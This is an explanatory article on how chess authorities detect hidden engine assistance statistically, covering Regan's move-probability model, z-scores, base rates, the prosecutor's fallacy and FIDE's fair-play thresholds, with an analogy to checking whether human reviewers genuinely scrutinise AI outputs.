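# Statistical detection of hidden engine help in chess and Go, and whether it can verify human oversight of AI

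## Two problems of inferring who made a decision

Cheating detection in chess and Go means working out from a player's moves and behavior whether they secretly took advice from a computer program during a game. Programs now play both games far better than people, and anyone can carry one in a pocket. Federations and playing websites therefore run statistical tests on finished games, collect data on how players act at the board or screen, and pass difficult cases to panels that decide whether the player cheated.

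A similar question comes up outside games, because many organizations have an AI system draft a decision, a diagnosis or a piece of code and ask a person to check the draft before it takes effect. The check works as oversight only if the person judges the draft. Someone who approves every draft without reading it can leave almost the same record as someone who reads every line, so whoever runs the process has to infer from indirect signs which one happened. The chess world has about twenty years of experience with a similar inference and has made some serious mistakes.

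### Engines, and why people cannot keep up with them

An engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves in chess or Go. A typical chess engine builds a tree of every available move, every reply to it, and so on, as many half-moves ahead as time allows. A half-move is one move by one side, and the number of half-moves searched is the search depth. At the end of each branch, the engine uses an evaluation function to score which side stands better and by how much. It then works back through the tree, assuming each side picks its best option, and returns the move with the best resulting score. Alpha-beta search lets it skip branches that cannot change the answer.

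Stockfish, a free engine, has been one of the strongest in the world for several years. Between 2020 and 2023 its developers replaced their hand-written evaluation rules with a neural network, which they train on millions of positions. They test changes to the playing code over tens of thousands of games against an older version, and by November 2026 their testing system had played more than ten billion games. The engine examines millions of positions a second and is as accurate in the fifth hour as in the first, whereas a grandmaster considers a handful of lines, gets tired and overlooks things.

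In 1997, it took a supercomputer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2022, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and one of the best-known specialists in chess cheating, said in the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* that ordinary code on a smartphone "can destroy any human player on the planet". Computers have also overtaken human players at Go. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

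The size of the gap is easiest to see in Elo ratings. An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from past results, and the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected scores. In the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, a lead of 198 to 206 rating points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 2000 should therefore score about 76 out of 100 against opponents rated 1800. After each game, the player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a coefficient that is 20 for many adult players. Beating one of those opponents raises the rating by 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points, and losing lowers it by 15.2.

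ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, 2804 points in December 2026. A public list of engine ratings puts Stockfish at about 3650. The difference of 846 points is rough because engines are rated in a separate pool, against other engines. But FIDE's table rounds the expected score to 1.0 for any lead above 735 points, so Stockfish's expected score would still be 1.0 if the difference were 100 points smaller.

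### How the advice reaches a player

*Article 11* of FIDE's Laws of Chess, on players' conduct, forbids players to use notes or any source of information or advice during a game. It also bans electronic devices from the venue unless the arbiter approves them. A player who is evidently carrying an unapproved device loses the game, unless the event sets a milder penalty. The arbiter may order a private search of a player's clothes, bags and body.

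People have got around these rules in several ways. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, a French player at home ran the games through a program and sent moves by text message to the team coach. The coach signalled the moves to the grandmaster Sébastien Feller by standing or sitting at particular tables in the hall. Igors Rausis, another grandmaster, used a phone in the toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg in 2019. Regan worked on a 2013 case in which a player felt buzzes against his thighs, apparently Morse code from a phone in his pocket.

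Cheating online requires no ingenuity, because a player can run the engine in another window or on a phone beside the keyboard, and no arbiter is in the room. High-level online events can ask for a second camera that shows the player and the desk from the side, but Regan pointed out that organizers of very large open tournaments cannot demand this of everybody.

A weak player who copies every engine move produces a game far above their level. A very strong player may need advice on only a move or two at the critical moment to win, which leaves much less evidence of cheating.

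Engines also have a legitimate use in chess, which complicates the inference. Top players prepare their openings with them, looking for new moves and for traps to set particular rivals. Regan observed that games now routinely run fifteen moves or more before anyone plays something new. A player can therefore reproduce the engine's choices in the opening from memory. The rules allow studying with an engine before a game but forbid consulting one during it, and the recorded moves can look the same in both cases.

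### Scoring moves and making mistakes about people

To test a game, an analyst compares the player's moves with the top choices of a chess or Go program, called the reference engine. If the engine ranks a knight move first in a chess position and the player chose a rook move, the analyst records a mismatch. The analyst usually does not know which program a cheat used, so the reference engine may be a different one. Its rankings are not definitive either, because a deeper search or a newer version can put a different move first.

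Counting matches treats a near miss and a blunder alike, so analysts also measure how much worse each move was than the engine's best move. *Computer move?*, an account of chess detection by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that engines express an advantage in pawns, so 0.76 means a lead worth about three quarters of a pawn. Centipawn loss is the difference in value between the engine's best move and the move played, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player 0.80 ahead and the move they choose leaves them 0.50 ahead, the loss is 30 centipawns. Four moves with losses of 0, 0, 30 and 10 have an average centipawn loss of 10.

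A low average is not evidence of engine help by itself, because good players have low averages. The analyst has to judge whether the moves are too good for this player, which requires knowing how honest players of the same rating perform (Regan's model predicts this from the rating) and how widely their results vary, usually measured by the standard deviation. Suppose honest players at some rating match the reference engine on 50% of their moves on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between 45% and 55%. A player who reaches 60% is two standard deviations above the average, which is a z-score of 2. About one honest result in 44 is that high or higher. For a z-score of 4.5, the cut-off that Oxera describes, it is about one in 300,000.

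Any cut-off will put some people on the wrong side. A false positive is an honest player whom the test flags. A cut-off of 2 would flag roughly 230 of 10,000 honest players. Sensitivity is the share of real cheats whom the test flags, so if 50 people cheat and the test flags 30, its sensitivity is 60%. (Oxera uses the word for an unrelated parameter in Regan's model, which describes how well a player tells slightly different moves apart.) Raising the cut-off flags fewer honest players but misses more cheats. Oxera says that no level is perfect and that the balance is a matter of judgment, which seems right, but it doesn't say who should make that judgment.

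A player's rating can also mislead because it follows results with a delay, so a teenager who has improved quickly may play far above their official rating without any help. Oxera gives the example of the period after the COVID-19 pandemic, when young players had trained for months but played few rated games.

False positives harm the people accused, and the chess player Vladimir Kramnik has been both accused and accuser. During the 2006 world championship match, the manager of his opponent, Veselin Topalov, published figures that supposedly showed Kramnik matching the moves of the engine Fritz 9. Regan could not reproduce most of the figures and found that the tool behind them was heavily biased toward finding cheating. In July 2026 FIDE announced that its Ethics & Disciplinary Commission had banned Kramnik for two years, the second of them suspended, over a long series of public statements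 about the grandmasters David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky and other players. The commission objected to the public naming of suspects before any institution had verified the suspicion, which exposed them to unjustified reputational and psychological harm. It did not rule on whether Kramnik's statistical method works, because it had never seen the method in full.

### The person who checks an AI's work

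Here, a reviewer is a person whose task is to approve, correct or reject an AI system's output. Examples include a claims handler who signs off refusals drafted by a model and a programmer who approves AI-written code.

Deference means accepting an AI output without forming one's own judgment of it. The claims handler defers if they confirm a refusal without opening the file. The refusal may well be correct. Deference concerns how a decision is made, so a reviewer can defer repeatedly and be right each time.

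Researchers who study how people use AI advice mostly use a different pair of terms. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of that research, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who defers to a correct answer commits neither error. Raees and Papangelis note that people using a highly accurate system may score well by accepting everything, but they do not count this as appropriate reliance, because such users are merely complying. This is the worrying case for oversight, because these users score well only while the system stays accurate.

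Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, even when correct information that contradicts it is available. For example, a pharmacist might read in a patient's chart that the patient is allergic to a drug, but approve it anyway because the software raised no alert. The problem is older than current AI and has occurred in aircraft cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants. Automation bias is one of several causes of deference. A reviewer with four hundred items to clear by five o'clock may defer to the machine without particularly trusting it.

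There is less evidence on this than the number of publications suggests. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, excluding those that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22. The studies include hardly any professionals who review AI outputs all day and whose jobs depend on it.

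### One inference under two sets of rules

An observer of a player or a reviewer sees only decisions and traces of behavior, and must infer whether a human mind produced the decisions. A player can copy a bishop sacrifice from a phone or find the same move after twenty minutes of thought, just as a reviewer can click to approve with or without reading carefully. A single decision is therefore very weak evidence, and the observer has to look at many decisions together, at what the person would probably have done alone, and at what else they were doing at the time.

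A player may not consult an engine at all, so matching its moves more closely than the player's strength can explain counts against them. But a person reviewing an AI's output has to see its answer, and is often right to accept it. If the AI is correct 95 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 95 outputs and a reviewer who never looks approves 100, so approval rates alone are misleading. What the reviewer did with the wrong outputs is more informative.

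Two further differences follow the cases around. A rated player arrives with a public estimate of their unaided strength, built from games in which outside help was against the rules, whereas few employers have any comparable figure for how well a reviewer does without the AI. And a chess cheat knows what they are doing and hides it. A deferring reviewer may sincerely believe that they checked. (A reviewer who secretly pastes the work into a second AI model is hiding something, and is much closer to the chess case.)

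Advanced chess, a format Kasparov introduced, resembles review more closely because each human openly consults an engine and makes the final choice. Regan examined advanced chess tournaments from 2005 to 2008 and found that the human-computer teams made better moves than a computer playing alone. That result applies to the engines of the time and is weak evidence of what a person could add to Stockfish today. Even then, nobody could have told from one good move whether the human had contributed to it.

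Chess and Go governing bodies have three tools for detecting secret help. Statistical tests compare a player's decisions with a machine's over many positions. Telemetry records how a player acts, such as the time they take, their clicks and their switches between windows. Fair-play panels weigh the statistics together with physical evidence and expert opinion, and must then decide whether a named player had help.

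## How move-match statistics work

The number of matches to expect from an honest player depends on the positions as well as the player's rating, because some moves are obvious. When one side captures a queen, nearly everybody recaptures if they can, and so does every engine. A game with many recaptures has a high move-match rate no matter who plays it.

Regan's statistical model is the best-known way to allow for this. Turk and Polson (2026) call it the de facto standard for chess in *Chess Signatures of Play*. For each position, the model estimates the probability that an honest player of a given rating chooses each legal move. It then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of matches.

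### A value for every legal move

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) sets out the basic model. Regan and Haworth had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 moves in every position, which covers practically every sensible option, and recorded how much worse it rated each move than the best one. The best-known earlier study had evaluated only the move played and the engine's first choice.

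In one example position, the five best moves lose 0, 0.04, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.39 pawns. A strong player might reasonably pick any of the first four, so matching the engine there is mildly informative. In another, the player has three legal moves, and the two that don't recapture lose more than nine pawns, about the value of a queen, so anybody would match the engine.

The raw losses need to be adjusted for the size of the advantage one side already has. Regan and Haworth found that when players were half a pawn ahead, their average error was 60–70% larger than in level positions. This is probably because people perceive a difference in value relative to the existing advantage, rather than because strong players suddenly get that much worse. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan, Macieja and Haworth therefore scale the losses with a logarithm. If the best move is worth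 v pawns to the player and the chosen move is worth w, and neither is negative, the scaled loss is ln(1 + v) − ln(1 + w). A slip from 0.20 to 0 has a scaled loss of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for a slip from 3.00 to 2.80.

These losses are almost the model's only input. The model contains no information about pieces, squares or openings. Regan and Haworth defended this choice, arguing that a measure is objective only if it doesn't adapt to a player's style or situation.

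### From losses to probabilities

Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, measures how well the player tells slightly different moves apart, and a lower value is better. Consistency, c, measures how reliably the player avoids clearly bad moves, and a higher value is better. If p_1 is the probability that the player chooses the engine's first choice, and d_i is the scaled loss of move i, the formula in Regan (2024), *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, is:

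p_i = p_1^exp((d_i/s)^c)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. So every probability is a power of p_1, and because p_1 is less than 1, a larger exponent makes a move less likely. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p_1, and a computer finds its value by trial and error.

Suppose a position has three legal moves with scaled losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the player has s = 0.1 and c = 0.5. Dividing the losses by s gives 0, 1 and 3. Raising these to the power 0.5 gives 0, 1 and 1.73, and applying exp gives exponents of 1, 2.72 and 5.65. The probabilities must sum to 1, so p_1 + p_1^2.72 + p_1^5.65 = 1, which gives p_1 ≈ 0.63. The other two moves have probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.08.

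For a player with s = 0.05, who is more sensitive to small differences, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. If s stays at 0.1 and c rises to 1, well above the values that Regan and Haworth found for real players, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.33 and less than 0.001, so the large mistake almost disappears while the small one remains common. If both alternatives to the best move lose a queen from a level position, a scaled loss of about 2.3 each, even the original player finds the best move 97% of the time.

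The double exponential is an unusual way to model choices. Economists normally make each option's probability a multiple of p_1, an approach that helped Daniel McFadden win the Nobel prize in 2000. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) reports that this simpler model works in much of machine learning but not in chess. When Regan fitted it to real games, it grossly underestimated how often people play the engine's second and third choices. The double exponential underestimates them only slightly. The argument for using it rests on this better fit and doesn't assume that players think this way.

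This version of Regan's model always rates the engine's first choice as the most likely move, even though many positions contain a tempting move whose flaw appears only on deeper analysis. Later versions add a parameter and also use each move's value at shallower search depths. They can rate an inferior move as the most likely choice in about 15% of positions, which raised the share of correct predictions by two or three percentage points.

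### Tying the parameters to Elo ratings

To find s and c for a given rating, Regan collects games between players close to that rating. He then picks the values for which the predicted number of matches and the predicted total loss equal the actual ones. Regan and Haworth used a somewhat different fitting method in 2011, so their predictions could miss. These are some of their results for games from 2006 to 2009:

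| Elo rating | s | c | Predicted matches | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 44.0% | 42.9% |
| 2000 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.2% | 56.3% |

Stronger players have a lower s and a higher c, as expected. At the lower ratings, the model predicted about one percentage point too many matches, which favors an accused player.

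The current model uses far more data. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) describes a training set of every available in-person game played at slow time controls from 2010 to 2019 in which both players were within 10 points of a marker rating. The markers run from 1025 to 2825 in steps of 25, and the selection is wider at both ends of the scale.

The match rates in the table are surprisingly close together. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, an article for chess arbiters, Regan gives expected rates against the newer engine Stockfish 16 of 39% at a rating of 1400 and 61% at 2800. An ordinary club player and the world's best therefore differ by only 22 percentage points, or about 1.6 points per 100 Elo. The difference is small partly because everyone finds the obvious moves. Regan calculates that if a fifth of positions have an obvious best move, the rates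 for the remaining positions range from almost 25% to just over 50%.

### From probabilities to a z-score

Regan compares a move choice to rolling a 1,000-sided die, on which a move with a probability of 0.29 takes up 290 sides. To test a player, he takes s and c from the player's rating, uses them to calculate the probability of each move in every position, and works out how often a player with that rating would be expected to play the engine's first choice.

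In a position where that move has probability p, the expected number of matches is p and the variance is p(1 − p). Adding these up over all positions gives the total expected matches and the total variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. The z-score is:

z = (matches − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p))

An obvious move has little influence on the result. If the probability of a match is 0.97, a match exceeds the expectation by only 0.03, compared with 0.7 if the probability is 0.3.

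A match rate above the expected rate gives a higher z-score when it is sustained over more moves. Suppose p is 0.5 in every position and a player matches 60%. After 100 moves, the player has 60 matches where 50 were expected, with a standard deviation of 5, so z = 2.0. The same rate gives z = 3.2 after 250 moves and z = 4.0 after 400. This happens because the excess grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

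Real samples are small because the analysis leaves out the opening, repeated positions and positions in which one side is already winning easily. Regan uses 200 relevant moves as a typical figure for a nine-game tournament. A match rate of 60% over 200 moves gives z = 2.8.

The narrow range of match rates makes this worse. Someone who gets enough help to play 200 points above their rating raises their match rate by only about 3 percentage points, and would need roughly 4,000 moves, or twenty such tournaments, to reach z = 4 on matches alone. By contrast, a player rated 1400 who matches like a 2800 player reaches z = 4.5 after only 100 moves. Regan also calculates z-scores for the scaled loss and for a looser count that treats any move equal in value to the engine's first choice as a match. About 8–10% of positions have more than one optimal move.

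The formula for z wrongly treats every move as an independent decision. A player who puts a knight on g3 intending to take it to d4 by way of e2 has largely decided the next two moves as well. If the engine's top line follows the same plan, all three moves match. The sample therefore contains less information than the same number of independent moves would, and honest players' results vary more than the formula predicts.

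Regan enlarges the standard deviation to account for dependence between moves. He removes shared opening moves, which would link one game to another, and within a game the dependence fades quickly as moves get further apart. According to his slides for *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, the correction lowers z by 10–15%. A raw score of 4.0 becomes 3.4 to 3.6, and the chance of an honest player reaching it by luck rises from about 1 in 32,000 to between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000.

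Even after the correction, z doesn't change if a player's matches move from easy positions to hard ones, because it is a total. Turk and Polson therefore propose a statistic that also uses the order of events.

### Screening first, then the full test

Evaluating every legal move takes a lot of computing. In *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, Acher and Esnault (2016) needed about six seconds per position on a basic machine to get only Stockfish's first choice at a depth of 20 half-moves. Their 270 million positions would have taken some 50 years on one computer, so they used a computing grid. Regan's full test takes hours per game, and a large open tournament produces hundreds of games.

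Regan therefore starts with a quick screening test, which can cover a whole tournament within an hour of the last game. It counts how often each player's moves match the engine's, measures their scaled centipawn loss, compares both with the averages for that rating, and combines them into a "Raw Outlier Index". The index is scaled like the number of heads in 100 fair coin flips, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Scores from 40 to 60 are normal. About one honest player in 750 reaches 65, which Regan labels an amber alert. He labels 70 orange and 75 red.

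Players sometimes get a high index without cheating. When Regan screened published games from 2023, one player rated in the 1400s had an index of 75 but scored only 4 points out of 9. A player who used an engine enough to reach that index could have expected a better result.

The screening test compares players with broad averages and doesn't adjust for how difficult their positions were. For example, a player rated 2100 should match about 50 times in 100 moves. In typical games, 20 of those 100 positions might have an obvious best move, which the player always finds, and the player might match 37.5% of the time in the other 80, for a total of 20 + 30 = 50 matches. If the player then has a run of games with many exchanges and checks, in which 40 positions are obvious, and matches 65 times, the screening index based on matches alone is 65.

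In the full test, the expected number of matches for this player in these positions is 40 + 0.375 × 60 = 62.5, with a standard deviation of 3.75. The z-score is (65 − 62.5) / 3.75 = 0.7, which is ordinary. Regan reports that the full test most often ends this way, with the positions proving more forcing than usual, and that a screening score above 65 often falls back into the normal range. He says that only the full test is fit for judging a player, and he reports the screening result on the coin-flip scale partly to discourage treating it as a verdict.

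### An Elo rating for the moves themselves

The model can take s and c from a rating and predict moves. Regan can also do the reverse, fitting s and c to the moves someone played and converting them into a rating, which he calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). The IPR depends on the quality of the moves, not on who won.

A simple average of the player's losses would not do, since a cautious player faces easier positions than an aggressive one. So Regan calculates how much a player with the fitted s and c would be expected to lose per move on a fixed set of reference positions. Regan, Macieja and Haworth took theirs from three world championship events, and with Rybka 3 they obtained this conversion:

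IPR = 3571 − 15413 × expected loss per move

An expected loss of 0.0572 gives an IPR of 2689, and a loss of 0.0883 gives 2210.

Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal, two world champions with different styles, tied for first place in Montreal in 1979. Regan found that Karpov had the better sensitivity, which fits his reputation for exploiting small advantages, and that Tal had the better consistency, meaning he survived sharp positions without blundering. Karpov's IPR was 2625, with a margin of error of 155 points, and Tal's was 2730, with a margin of 185, so the ratings don't show which of them played better.

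The uncertainty is larger still for shorter events. In the 2011 Canadian Open, Regan's own results corresponded to a rating of 2268, but his IPR was 2525, with an interval from 2242 to 2809. That interval extends from national master to world champion strength, which makes the IPR poor grounds for an accusation. IPRs are much more useful as averages over many players, because individual errors then largely cancel out.

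### Checking the model on honest games

A detection model has to give honest players ordinary scores, so Regan's main check uses games he has good reason to think are honest. He assembles artificial competitors, called "Frankenstein Players", from randomly chosen parts of the training games. He then computes a z-score for each one and compares the distribution of these scores with the bell curve. If the model is right, about 1 in 740 of these players should score 3 or more.

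Regan has run millions of these trials at all rating levels, emphasizing sets of 4, 9 and 16 games. He also uses them to set how much he enlarges the standard deviation to allow for dependent moves. So the good fit is partly built in. He adjusts the model until the upper half of the curve matches, using games from the same collection he trained it on. A few undetected cheats in that collection would do little harm, since they would only slightly raise the number of matches expected from everyone.

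The trials include no cheats, so they cannot show how many the model would catch. In his list of criteria, Regan answers "Yes" to whether the model is safe for honest players and "Can improve?" to whether it is sensitive enough.

### Players whose ratings are out of date

The method relies on the player's rating being accurate. The model predicts too few matches with the engine's moves for young players whose ratings lag behind their strength, and the pandemic widened that gap by freezing official ratings for months or years.

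In summer 2023, Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player rated 1845, beat several much higher-rated opponents at a tournament in Spain, which led to rumors of cheating. Regan replied in a blog post, *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), that her rating was badly out of date and estimated it at 2398. If match rate rises linearly between ratings of 1400 and 2800, that 553-point difference corresponds to almost 9 percentage points in match rate. Over 200 moves, an honest player whose rating was too low by that much would have an average z-score of about 2.5 before any correction.

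Regan had already published a remedy in *Pandemic Lag* (2021). For every month since April 2020, he added 15 Elo points to the ratings of most young players and 25 to the ratings of those born in 2008 or later, with smaller additions above 2000. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope formula, but it has worked well for whole tournaments. At an open event in Astana in July 2023, it raised the ratings of 63 of the 108 players, with an average adjustment of 229 points. The field's average adjusted rating was 2341, and its average IPR was 2347. At an event in Biel, the two averages were 2408 and 2383.

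Ratings are easier to estimate accurately for a field of players than for one person. Regan noticed that the formula tends to overestimate teenage girls, and a version that allows for this puts Sarayu at 2224, 174 points lower. He also derived the formula from online youth events in which he believed a considerable number of players were cheating, and he was unsure how many of the highest scores to discard. If he kept too many, he would have counted some of the cheating as natural improvement. The later in-person results make a large error of that kind unlikely. When an individual player is accused, he says he works out a more specific rating for them.

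More data makes the effect of a wrong rating worse. If a rating is 50 points too low, the player's z-score is too high by only about 0.2 after 200 moves, but by about 1.3 after 300 online games, or perhaps 6,700 moves. This happens because the error from the wrong rating grows in proportion to the number of moves, while random variation grows with the square root. Regan warns about this case, and his validation trials went no higher than 16 games.

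### Which engine, and how deep

With Regan's settings, two top engines choose the same move only 75–80% of the time. Someone who copies every move from one engine will therefore match another engine's moves at a rate well under 100%, but still far above the 61% expected of a player rated 2800. The meaning of s and c also depends on the engine, so each new engine requires a new calibration. Karpov's s of 0.016 came from Stockfish 11 and is not comparable with the 0.078 that Regan and Haworth found with Rybka 3 for 2700-rated players.

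*On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess* (Barnes and Hernandez-Castro, 2015) showed that a game has no definitive match rate, even with a single engine. The rate varies with search depth. It can also vary between two runs with identical settings if the engine uses several processor threads, because small timing differences alter the search.

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro also looked for honest games that could be mistaken for cheating. According to a chess blogger's summary, *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), they analyzed 120,000 games, most of them played before engines could help a strong player. In New York in 1889, Max Weiss played 26 moves in a row that the engine rated as perfect. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that there is a serious risk of many false positives and that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe as evidence of cheating.

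The evidence from Barnes and Hernandez-Castro is a strong argument against counting raw matches, but a weaker one against Regan's method. If every move had a 0.6 probability of matching the engine's choice, a run of 26 matches would happen about once in 600,000 attempts. At 0.85, which is realistic when the moves are fairly obvious, it would happen about once in 70. Regan's model is designed to distinguish these two cases, which a raw count cannot do. He also combines several games, whereas Barnes and Hernandez-Castro searched a very large collection for the most extreme single games.

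Their point about unstable engine output does apply to him. He deals with it by using the same engine settings for everyone and analysing every move from 9 to 60. This makes the numbers comparable between players, though it doesn't make the engine's choices definitive. It also guards against a common mistake by accusers. An engine's top move often changes during its search, and someone watching at home may count a match if the suspect's move appears on top at any moment.

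### Models trained to predict human moves

Regan starts from an engine's evaluation of each move and estimates how often people will play that move. Other researchers train neural networks directly on human games to predict what a person will play. The best known of these networks is Maia. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes the original version as a set of nine models for ratings from 1100 to 1900. Its successor, Maia-2, covers all levels with one model.

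Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, the latest version of Maia, in *Chessformer*. They trained it on fast games from the website Lichess, giving it the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. On a test set of 884,049 positions, it predicted the human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia.

A network like Maia could help detect cheats because it works from the board itself. It can learn that people tend to overlook long backward moves, or that they will play a natural-looking move that loses. Regan's model can pick up such habits only as far as they show in the engine's values. Maia also assigns a probability to each move, so in principle an analyst could put its probabilities into the same formula for z.

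There are good reasons not to do this straight away. Maia-3 was trained on fast online games, where people play differently than in slow tournaments and cheat far more often. Maia's accuracy figures measure how well it predicts the most likely move, and they don't show whether it gets the extreme end of a bell curve right. Maia-2 has a more basic problem. Its highest rating category starts at 2000, according to *Playing Dumb* (2026), so it would expect the same moves from a good club player and a grandmaster. Regan's model also has only a few parameters, which makes it easier to explain to a panel than a network with 79 million when a player's career is at stake.

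A network could also learn how one player chooses moves, which would reduce the dependence on ratings. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining Maia on a single person's games improves its predictions by 4 to 5 percentage points with at least 5,000 games, but doesn't help with about 1,000. A newer method, Maia4All, can adapt to a player from about 20 games. A personal baseline still goes out of date when a teenager improves, and if the player was already cheating in the earlier games, the baseline will include the engine's moves as part of their normal play.

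## From a z-score to a verdict

An honest player would get a z-score of 4 or higher by luck in about one performance out of 31,600. The chance that a player with such a score cheated also depends on the base rate, which is the share of players in the tested group who cheat. Treating 1 in 31,600 as the chance that the player is innocent ignores the base rate, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

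In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan very roughly estimates the rate of cheating at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 online. Suppose 316,000 people each play one in-person tournament and 1 in 10,000 of them cheats, which makes about 32 cheats. About ten of the honest players will reach a z-score of 4 by luck. If all the cheats reach it too, the odds that any one of the high scorers cheated are about 3 to 1.

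If 1 in 50 players cheats, as may be the case online, the same crowd contains more than 6,300 cheats and still only about ten lucky honest players. The odds that a player with the same z-score cheated are now over 600 to 1.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the imaginary crowd:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a cheat scores this high ÷ chance that an honest player does)

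With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that a player is cheating are 1 to 9,999 before the test. An honest player has a 1 in 31,574 chance of a z-score of 4 or more. If a cheat is certain to score that high, such a score raises the odds to 31,574 / 9,999, or about 3.2 to 1. The table gives the odds for other scores and base rates, on the same assumption.

| z-score of at least | Honest players who reach it | 1 in 10,000 cheats (in person) | 1 in 100 cheats (online) | 1 in 50 cheats (online) |
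|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 1 to 62 | 1.6 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3.2 to 1 | 320 to 1 | 640 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9.4 to 1 | 950 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |

The assumption that every cheat scores this high is unrealistic. Someone who copies every move will probably reach 4 in a long enough event, but someone who looks at the engine twice a game probably won't. If only one cheat in ten scores this high, all the odds of cheating in the table fall by a factor of ten. For a score of 4, the odds are then about 3 to 1 that an in-person player is honest, and 64 to 1 that an online player is cheating.

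Regan disagrees. He argues that if a test catches only a tenth of the cheats, it will also flag the one lucky honest player only a tenth of the time, which leaves the odds at 600 to 1. This would be right for a faulty detector that missed nine in ten brilliant performances, whoever produced them. But Regan scales his z-scores so that one honest player in 31,574 reaches 4. Cheats mostly escape because they took too little help to play brilliantly, which lowers the chance that a cheat scores 4 but not the chance that an honest player does.

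A cheat whose help lets them play 200 points above their rating has an average z-score of slightly under 1 in a typical tournament, counting only matches with the engine's moves. Only about one such cheat in a thousand would reach 4. If every in-person cheat were like this, the odds would still be roughly 300 to 1 that a player with a score of 4 was honest. Real cheats vary, and nobody knows the mix, so the figures in the table are upper limits for those base rates.

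### Searching through many players

An extreme score is less surprising if someone searched many performances to find it, which is known as the look-elsewhere effect. Suppose players complete 300,000 rated tournament performances a year and nobody cheats. Nine or ten of those performances would still have a z-score of 4 or more, and a score of 5 would occur about once in twelve years. In a single open tournament with 500 honest players, the chance that one of them reaches 4 is about 1 in 60. Regan advises asking how many other players one could have tested in the same tournament, on the same weekend and over the whole year.

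Base rates already account for part of this. If an analyst tests everybody once, doubling the number of players doubles both the cheats and the lucky honest players, so the odds that a flagged player cheated stay the same. But the calculation doesn't account for picking out a player's best result from several. About one in 1,600 honest players who enter twenty tournaments will reach a z-score of 4 in at least one of them. An accuser who also tries single games, pairs of tournaments and particular months has many more chances to find a high score, and usually can't say afterwards how many.

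### FIDE's thresholds and the presumption of cheating

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set z-score thresholds of 4.25 online and 5.00 over the board for cases where the moves are the only evidence. The score combines Regan's z-scores for the two kinds of match and for scaled loss. His method is the only one FIDE has approved.

The thresholds are meant to satisfy "comfortable satisfaction", the legal standard that the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) uses in disciplinary cases. It is stricter than the balance of probabilities, which only requires a claim to be more likely true than false, and less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Regan reads it as 99% to 99.9% confidence, or odds of roughly 100 to 1 up to 1,000 to 1, and FIDE uses the same range for chess. He considers 99.5% about right, which means accepting one wrong decision in 200, but says the target should depend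 on how serious the consequences are. On these numbers, a z-score of 4 from in-person play meets the balance of probabilities but falls far short of comfortable satisfaction.

FIDE puts the odds of cheating at its online threshold at about 1,000 to 1, which fits a base rate of 1 cheat in 100 players. In person, a score of 5.00 gives odds of about 350 to 1 if 1 in 10,000 players cheats. Both figures assume that nearly every cheat reaches the threshold, which is even less likely at 5 than at 4. If only one in ten does, the in-person odds fall to 35 to 1, a probability of 97%, which is below FIDE's own range. There is also little direct evidence that an honest player's chance of scoring 5.00 or higher is 1 in 3.5 million, because even Regan's millions of validation trials should produce only a few scores that high.

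A score above the threshold creates a presumption of cheating. If FIDE's Fair Play Commission then opens disciplinary proceedings, the player has to prove their innocence, whereas normally the accuser has to prove guilt. FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024), which compares the regulations before and after their last major revision, shows only trivial edits to this rule. FIDE's ethics commission was still citing the November 2024 version of the regulations in July 2026.

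The presumption is defensible, because a player who hides a device well leaves no evidence except the moves and, without such a rule, could deny everything. But an innocent player can't prove that they never looked at a phone, and the clause doesn't specify what would count as a rebuttal.

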